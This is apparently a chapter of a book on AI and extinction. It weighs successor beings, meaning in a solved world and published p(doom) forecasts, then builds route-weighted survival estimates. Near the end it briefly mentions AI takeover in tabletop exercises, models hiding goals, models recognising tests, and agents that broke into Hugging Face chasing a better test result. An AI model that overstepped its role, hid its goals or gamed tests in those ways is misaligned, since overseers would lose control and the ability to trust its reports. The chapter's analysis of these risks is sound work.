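The easiest successors to accept are people who have changed themselves. Gene editing, drugs or implants might make people healthier and cleverer, one generation at a time. Their children would still grow up in human families, and there might never be a day when a new species began. A person born in 2126 with edited genes would clearly satisfy the 2126 claim. But after ten thousand years of such changes, their descendants might have no more in common with us than we have with *Homo erectus*.

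Digital minds copied from brains would be a more sudden change. An upload might remember a human childhood and love the same people as the original did, but it would have no living body. Nobody knows whether it would be conscious, and philosophers disagree about whether it would be the same person or only a copy. If everyone uploaded through scans that destroyed their brains, and the uploads weren't conscious, everyone would be dead while the world appeared to carry on as usual. Counting people would also become difficult, since one upload could run as a million copies.

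AI successors would not share our bodies or anyone's memories. Their link to us would be that people designed them and trained them on human writing. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec considered this kind of link enough to call future robots humanity's offspring, who would inherit our culture and outgrow us.

The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also allow for non-biological descendants in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, where they use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and any descendants with at least comparable moral status. Some utilitarians add that every generation already dies and leaves the world to others with different values. A Roman from the year 126 might find our world very strange, but few people think humanity's future has been lost since then.

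This is a serious argument against treating silicon as worthless, but it shows only that AI successors could be valuable, and the ones we get might not be. Suppose there is a 60% chance that they are conscious and, if they are, a 50% chance that their lives are worth living. Then there is only a 30% chance that replacing humanity leaves conscious successors with lives worth living. The comparison with generations is also incomplete, because parents usually want their successors to exist and raise them, whereas an AI might replace people by force. Even those who think the successors would be just as valuable can regard the deaths of everyone alive as a terrible loss.

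Other philosophers think that preferring human beings needs no further justification. In his essay *The Human Prejudice* (2006), Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who want to manage the Earth and conclude that it would be better without us. He thought that a person who sided with them because their reasoning was impartial would have misunderstood what ethics is for. In his view, values are part of a human way of life, and there is no point of view outside all of them from which species could be ranked. His critics reply that racists could defend loyalty to their race in the same way. Williams answered that racists usually feel they have to give reasons, which turn out to be false, whereas "it's a human being" is already a reason to help somebody.

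G. A. Cohen offered a more general defence of keeping what we have. He thought that people have reason to preserve a particular valuable thing even if something slightly better could replace it, as someone might refuse to exchange an old friend for a more amusing one. On that view, a person can accept that AI minds might be wonderful and still think that replacing humanity with them would be a loss.

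### What people would do in a solved world

If people survive alongside far more capable machines, there may be little that anyone needs them to do. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) examines this possibility, assuming that the transition has gone well, technology has developed about as far as it can, and machines do every job better than people.

In what he calls shallow redundancy, people no longer have to earn a living but still have plenty of reasons to make an effort in their free time. Deep redundancy removes many of those reasons too. People wouldn't need to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to study if a device could give them the knowledge. Even raising a child might lose part of its purpose if a machine could do it better.

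Bostrom thinks life in such a world could still be very good. People could feel great pleasure and have rich experiences of art, nature or one another. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree to use only clubs to get the ball into the hole. Some purposes would come from other people. For example, if your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a better singer can't do it for you, and a machine can't keep your promise to look after a grave.

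These last purposes depend on a community of people who care who does what, so they fit a future of human beings or close descendants better than one of unrelated AIs. Bostrom also considers beings who have improved themselves so much that it is unclear whether they are still the same people. He is answering those who think a solved world would be pointless. He assumes from the start that everything has gone well, so the book can't show that we will reach such a world.

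### What the living need to continue after them

People alive now also have a stake in what comes later. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler uses "afterlife" to mean other people going on living after we die. He asks you to imagine that you will live a life of normal length, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. Scheffler thinks most people would be horrified and many of their projects would start to seem pointless, even though their own lives would be no shorter.

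Concern for the people who would die in the collision might explain that reaction, so Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has been able to have a baby for decades. Nobody in this case would die early. He thinks people would still lose heart, and some would find it hard to care even about music or food. He concludes that in some ways the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival, since most of us live meaningful lives while knowing that we will die.

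Scheffler's conjecture about how people would react if nobody came after them may be exaggerated. Harry Frankfurt, who comments in the same book, points out that friendship, music and relieving someone's pain would still be worthwhile. Scheffler's best examples are projects that need later people, such as the search for a cancer cure that may take a century to find.

The timing of extinction also matters, since hardly anyone loses interest in their work when they learn that the Sun will make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. So Scheffler's argument explains why people need a fairly long human future but doesn't show that they need an endless one. A fertility rate of 1.6 wouldn't have the effect he describes either, because for many centuries every generation would still have another after it.

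His examples also help to show that different people need different kinds of successors. The cancer researcher needs future beings who can get cancer. A historian or composer might be satisfied with digital minds that could understand the work, while someone keeping up a religious tradition might want human families to pass it on. An unrelated AI civilisation would continue very little of what many people now living care about, even if it were full of happy minds.

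### A checklist for claims about humanity's future

Many claims about humanity's future imply less than they seem to. In the table, "left open" means the claim could come true either way. For a proposal or an imagined world, the entries describe what would follow if it were realized.

| Claim or proposal | Biological humans? | Human control? | Would successors be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations population projections | Yes | Left open | No |
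| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' limit on natural extinction risk | Yes, as *Homo sapiens* | Left open | No |
| Avoiding existential catastrophe, as Bostrom defined it in 2002 | Left open | Left open | Yes, if they fulfil the potential of intelligent life |
| Ord's existential security | Left open | Yes, by "humanity" in a broad sense | Yes |
| A "human" future in Greaves and MacAskill's sense | Left open | Left open | Yes, with comparable moral status |
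| Finneron-Burns's narrower "humanity" | Yes, living in a flourishing culture | Left open | No |
| The future in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* | Left open | No | Yes, if they originate in human civilisation |
| MacAskill's viatopia | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Plan A's good ending | Yes | Over ordinary policy, but not the launch of nuclear weapons | No |
| Aguirre's world of AI tools | Yes | Yes | No |
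| Bostrom's solved world in *Deep Utopia* | Perhaps greatly changed | Left open | Left open |

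## Putting a probability on the whole argument

The published estimates of humanity's chances differ both in how high they are and in what they mean by survival. Some concern civilisation, others the species or human control over the future, and several have no date. They all rest on judgement, since nobody has a scientific way to work out the odds of AI killing everyone, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out. They are still useful to a reader who knows what each one measures and how its author reached it.

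### Estimates by individuals

In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. He offered no calculation. A collapse that left a billion people farming by hand would count as a failure to survive by his definition, so someone can agree with Rees and still think that people will almost certainly be alive in 2126.

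Ord's one in six, from 2020, covers existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He judged each danger separately.

| Danger | Ord's estimate for the next hundred years |
|---|---|
| Hostile or misaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Human-made dangers nobody has foreseen | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as a lasting tyranny | 1 in 50 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
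| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he got the AI figure by multiplying two others. He saw a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. After six more years of rapid progress, the 50% looks low. Raising it to 90% and changing nothing else would give 18% for AI and about one in four for the total. This revision is not Ord's. When he returned to his estimates in 2024, he described which way several of the risks had moved but gave no new total.

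People in the AI industry usually state their "p(doom)", a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that accompanies a book on AI and extinction, warns that definitions, dates and conditions vary too much for direct comparison. It also marks the estimates of people who lead or helped found AI companies. One of them, Amodei, gave a 25% chance in September 2025 that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean almost anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

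Estimates that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave in 2023 show how much the wording matters. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%. But he put the chance that humanity would in some way irreversibly spoil its future within those ten years at 46%. Someone could correctly quote either 20% or 46% as "Christiano's p(doom)".

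### The 2022 tournament

Clancy took the forecasts for biology from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The organisers asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100, and defined extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median forecasts follow.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
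| More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts in the last row are the AI specialists. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* converts the figures in that row into yearly risks so that readers can compare them with regulators' limits for other industries. Spread over 78 years, the risks are roughly 1 in 20,000 a year for the superforecasters and 1 in 2,600 for the AI specialists.

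Spreading the risk in the first row evenly over time in the same way gives rough probabilities for the dated claims. The superforecasters' figure implies about a 0.4% chance of extinction by 2060 and a 1.3% chance by 2126. The experts' figure implies chances of about 2.7% and 7.6%. But an even spread describes a transition risk badly. If superintelligence arrives in the 2030s, most of the risk from creating it comes before 2060 and very little after 2100.

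The method was unusually careful. According to Clancy, participants first forecast alone, then discussed their answers in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged the groups for a second debate, and finally let everyone read what the other groups had written. Participants could change their answers at each stage, and many spent dozens of hours on the task.

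Paying people for accuracy was harder. The organisers offered prizes for accurate answers to questions that would be settled by 2024 or 2030. For some long-range questions, they instead rewarded participants for correctly guessing what the others would say, which doesn't show whose forecasts are right.

The experts were not a random sample of their professions either. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about extinction is common in that movement. People may have joined the movement because they had studied the dangers, or the other way around.

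### Why the two groups did not converge

Months of debate barely reduced the gap between superforecasters and experts. Both groups had read the same arguments by the end, so a simple lack of information can't explain it. The gap may have persisted partly because neither group had much reason to defer to the other. Experts could say that the superforecasters didn't know the subject, and superforecasters could say that the experts had no record of forecasting questions whose answers could be checked, as they themselves did.

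In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical. They spent about eight weeks on one question, the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The groups agreed that powerful AI had about a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. They also expected to learn little from the next few years, since even the answer to the most informative short-term question they could find would have closed only a small part of the gap.

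They differed more over what to assume before the evidence is in, and forecasting skill can't settle which side has the burden of proof. The sceptics thought extinction was such an extraordinary outcome that predicting it required strong evidence, and that people would respond to trouble as it appeared. The worried group thought creating something more capable than humans was dangerous by default.

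When the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including great falls in population or well-being, the two groups nearly agreed. The worried group gave these disasters a 40% chance and the sceptics gave them 30%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how soon disaster would come and how severe it would be. Which group is right matters a great deal for the 2126 claim but may matter much less for the indefinite claim, since even the sceptics thought there was a substantial chance that AI would eventually do enormous harm.

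### Newer surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* is the largest survey of AI researchers. The research group AI Impacts carried it out in 2023 and published it in 2024. It covers 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in leading journals. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, within a hundred years was 5%. The mean was 14%, pulled up by a minority with very high estimates. Because the question combines extinction with disempowerment, a respondent who answered 5% could believe that people would survive in almost all of those cases.

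Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts helps explain the spread. He found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they may not be able to control. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the argument that systems with many different goals would all have reason to seek power. The argument may be wrong, but most of these experts can't have rejected it, because they hadn't heard of it. Experts in building AI systems are therefore not necessarily experts in how those systems might endanger people.

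The Forecasting Research Institute also began regularly surveying a panel of AI experts and superforecasters in 2025. The early questions were mostly about how fast AI would improve and how people would use it, so the answers are more useful for estimating when a dangerous transition might come than whether humanity would survive one.

### What the forecasters got wrong about AI

In 2025 the institute checked the tournament's short-term forecasts. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. Two companies' systems reached that standard in July 2025. Across four tests of AI, including the Olympiad, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

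The extinction forecasts aren't necessarily far too low as well. A forecast of extinction by AI multiplies the chance that powerful AI arrives in time by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. A forecaster who put these at 75% and 0.5% would arrive at about the superforecasters' 0.38%. Learning that powerful AI is certain to arrive would raise the total only to 0.5%. The total is low mainly because of the second estimate, and AI's performance on mathematics problems gives little evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone.

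Earlier arrival moves the risk into the period before 2060 and leaves less time for alignment research, which is a reason to raise the second number too. Forecasters who were surprised by what AI could do may also be underestimating what a hostile system could do. But the experts were wrong in the same direction, and the institute found no clear link between participants' short-range accuracy and how much extinction risk they expected. The record is a good reason to trust both groups less on dates, but it doesn't show which group to believe about survival.

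### How a detailed story misleads

Survey respondents estimate the probability directly. The alternative is to calculate it from a step-by-step account, which introduces two errors, one that raises the estimate and one that lowers it.

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters at a conference to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked others to estimate the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because every case of it is also a case of the first. Yet the typical answers were about 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Tversky and Kahneman called this the conjunction fallacy. The invasion made the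 suspension easier to believe because it supplied a reason, even though requiring both events made the forecast less probable.

The AI Impacts survey may contain another example. Some respondents gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI advances would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Others were asked the narrower question of whether this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. Because different people answered the two questions, chance could explain the difference.

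Readers of Plan A feel the same pull towards expecting survival, and readers of *AI 2027* towards expecting catastrophe. They can guard against it by writing down how likely they think that outcome is before reading the story. They should then change the number only if the story reveals a route or an obstacle they had overlooked.

### How a long list of steps misleads

Yudkowsky named the opposite error the multiple-stage fallacy. His example comes from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump about an even chance at each and arrived at about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. One result can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but the method tends to give estimates that are too low. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so a long enough list makes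 anything look unlikely. They also forget that the outcome could happen another way, and that success at one stage is evidence about the next.

That last point can change a total substantially. In the earlier illustration for Plan A, seven independent steps with an 80% chance each all work 21% of the time. But suppose the chance of each step depends on whether two governments come to fear superintelligence, and there is an even chance they will. Each step has a 95% chance if they do and a 65% chance if they don't. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all seven work rises to about 37%.

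The same fallacy can make catastrophe look too unlikely. In 2021 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the argument for an AI catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, which multiply to about 5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five would raise the total to 12%, though each change would look modest on its own. Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to above 10%.

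Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, adds that with this kind of model the uncertainty about each step matters at least as much as the central estimate. Suppose there are six steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The average chance of catastrophe is 0.5^6, or 1.6%, the same as if each step were known to have a 50% chance. But in about two-thirds of cases the chance is below 0.5%, while in one case out of 64 it is 26%. Bates takes the optimistic view that we probably live in a low-risk world, though he admits that a pessimist could stress how bad the remaining worlds are. Someone who has to state one probability should still use the average.

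We can also estimate the chance of doom from the ways humanity could survive AI. *AI Survival Stories* (2025), by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, describes four. Science might never produce extremely powerful systems, or people might ban them. If such systems do exist, their goals might not lead them to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable any whose goals would. Doom requires all four to fail. If each story has a 50% chance of coming true once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, the chance of doom is 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is one in ten thousand.

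They use this to challenge optimists. Even if there is an 80% chance that extremely powerful AI never emerges, keeping the probability of doom below 5% requires at least a 75% chance that people survive it if it does. Their definition of "doom" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, and their estimates cover a few thousand years, so the results don't apply directly to any of the three dated claims.

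The condition "once the earlier ones have failed" is hard to apply. The estimate of the chance that oversight works has to assume that powerful AI exists, no ban held, and the systems have goals that conflict with ours. That chance is probably much lower than the chance that oversight works in general, and using the general figure would make doom look too unlikely. The list of stories may also be incomplete, which would make doom look too likely. For instance, several hostile AI systems might hold one another in check and leave people alive.

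### Adding up the routes

Both errors are easier to avoid if the calculation covers every route the world might take. The routes must not overlap, and together they must include every possibility, so one of them usually has to be "anything else". Multiplying the probability of each route by the chance of surviving it, then adding the results, gives the overall chance of survival. The probabilities of the routes must add up to 100%, which keeps a vivid story from getting too much weight. It also keeps a long list of steps from reducing the chance of survival to almost nothing, because any probability one route loses goes to the others.

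This example uses the odds that Rodriguez and Cox report for Plan A. It assumes a 10% chance of a verified slowdown, within the reported range of 5% to 20%, and an 85% chance of surviving it, to match Kokotajlo's 15% risk of catastrophe. That route adds 0.10 × 0.85, or 8.5 percentage points, to the total chance of survival. For the total to reach 50%, the remaining 90% of cases must add 41.5 points, which requires an average survival chance of 0.415/0.9, or about 46%, in those cases.

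At a 5% chance of a slowdown, the other routes would need to average 48%, and at 20% they would need 41%. The next table gives the total for several averages.

| Average survival on the other routes | Total if a slowdown has a 5% chance | Total at 10% | Total at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 27% | 33% |
| 40% | 42% | 45% | 49% |
| 60% | 61% | 63% | 65% |
| 80% | 80% | 81% | 81% |

Quadrupling the chance of the slowdown never adds more than ten percentage points to the result, while raising the average for the other routes from 20% to 80% adds about fifty. So the result depends mostly on what happens when nobody carries out a plan, which detailed scenarios describe least.

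Even the 5% to 20% estimate is unsettled. A guide to the scenario by the Japanese company Timewell gives the authors' range for Plan A as 3% to 15%, and their range for a race at full speed, which they consider the most likely path, as 25% to 50%. The figures may come from different dates or use different definitions. According to the legal website Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his mind about how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. With a 3% chance of a slowdown, the other routes would need to average 49%, so this uncertainty has little effect on the total.

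It is better to divide up the other routes. The chances below are illustrative and fit Timewell's ranges, and the last two columns are for two imaginary readers.

| Route | Chance | Survival, worried reader | Survival, confident reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown | 10% | 85% | 85% |
| Race at full speed | 40% | 25% | 80% |
| Some slowing, without a deal | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Indefinite halt | 5% | 80% | 90% |
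| Anything else, including AI that improves much more slowly | 15% | 90% | 98% |
| Total | 100% | 48% | 85% |

The two readers agree about the slowdown and about how likely each route is. Most of the 37-point gap between their totals comes from the race, where changing the probability of survival by ten points changes the total by four. Kokotajlo would side with the worried reader on that probability, while the sceptics of 2023 would accept the confident reader's figure or give a higher one.

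Kokotajlo's evidence includes about a hundred tabletop exercises in which participants play governments, companies and AIs. In most of them, the world races to develop AI, and by the end the AIs could easily take over if they wanted to. The person playing the AIs often decides whether they want to, so the exercises can show how much power people might give AI under pressure, but not how likely AI is to be hostile. About ten exercises began with the United States and China already interested in a deal like Plan A. These went much better on average, although roughly two ended in an AI takeover. The share without a takeover, about 80%, is close to an 85% survival rate, but ten games among people the organisers chose are weak evidence for that rate.

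All these inputs are either one group's judgements or only illustrative. The totals also measure the chance of avoiding catastrophe, a category that includes an irreversible concentration of power as well as extinction. If half of the catastrophes left people alive, the worried reader's 48% would become a 74% chance that people survive the transition. The totals also leave out dangers other than AI. Adding those at Ord's figures would lower the 48% chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 44%.

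### Observations that should change the estimate

Anyone who gives an estimate should say in advance what would change it, and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this with conditional trees, asking people what they would think of AI risk if a particular event happened and if it didn't. The average of the two answers, weighted by how likely the event is to happen or not, has to equal the original estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 20% and sees a 10% chance that American and Chinese inspectors will be working in each other's data centres by 2030. If that would lower their estimate to 11%, then its absence has to raise it to 21%, because 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 21% is 20%. Unlikely good news should therefore lower an estimate much more than its absence raises it.

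Several things should raise the estimate of survival:

- Rival governments let each other's inspectors verify what their chips are doing, or the United States first puts binding limits on how much computing power its own companies can spend on AI research.
- One team gives a model a hidden goal and trains it to conceal that goal, and other teams who don't know the goal find it nearly every time.
- AI systems keep the values people tried to give them when they gain new powers and meet situations unlike their training.
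- Governments make DNA screening compulsory, and the number of usable nuclear warheads starts to fall.

Others should lower it:

- Regulators or outside evaluators approve a system that then causes serious harm in a way their tests missed. Kokotajlo considers this the likeliest way for Plan A itself to fail, especially in its early years.
- Models from several companies turn out to share the same hidden fault.
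- A company automates most of its research and its progress speeds up sharply while no law limits the pace.
- Training becomes so cheap that a small hidden project could catch up with the leaders.
- A country uses a nuclear weapon, or an engineered disease spreads widely before anyone detects it.

Some of these tests have begun to give results. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) examined the argument that superhuman AI would destroy humanity and described what the world might look like if each gap in the argument mattered. In one sketch, customers mostly want systems that turn an input into an output, such as image generators, and training never produces an agent unexpectedly. Companies now sell agents widely, which weakens that reassurance. In another, AI systems make strategic plans for a business or a political party but never try to seize anything beyond their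 role. The agents that broke into Hugging Face went well beyond their role, though they appear to have been pursuing a better test result rather than lasting power. In her most hopeful sketch, AI usually ends up caring about what people trained it to care about, as far as anyone can tell. Whether that is true remains an open question, and will for as long as models can recognise when someone is testing them.
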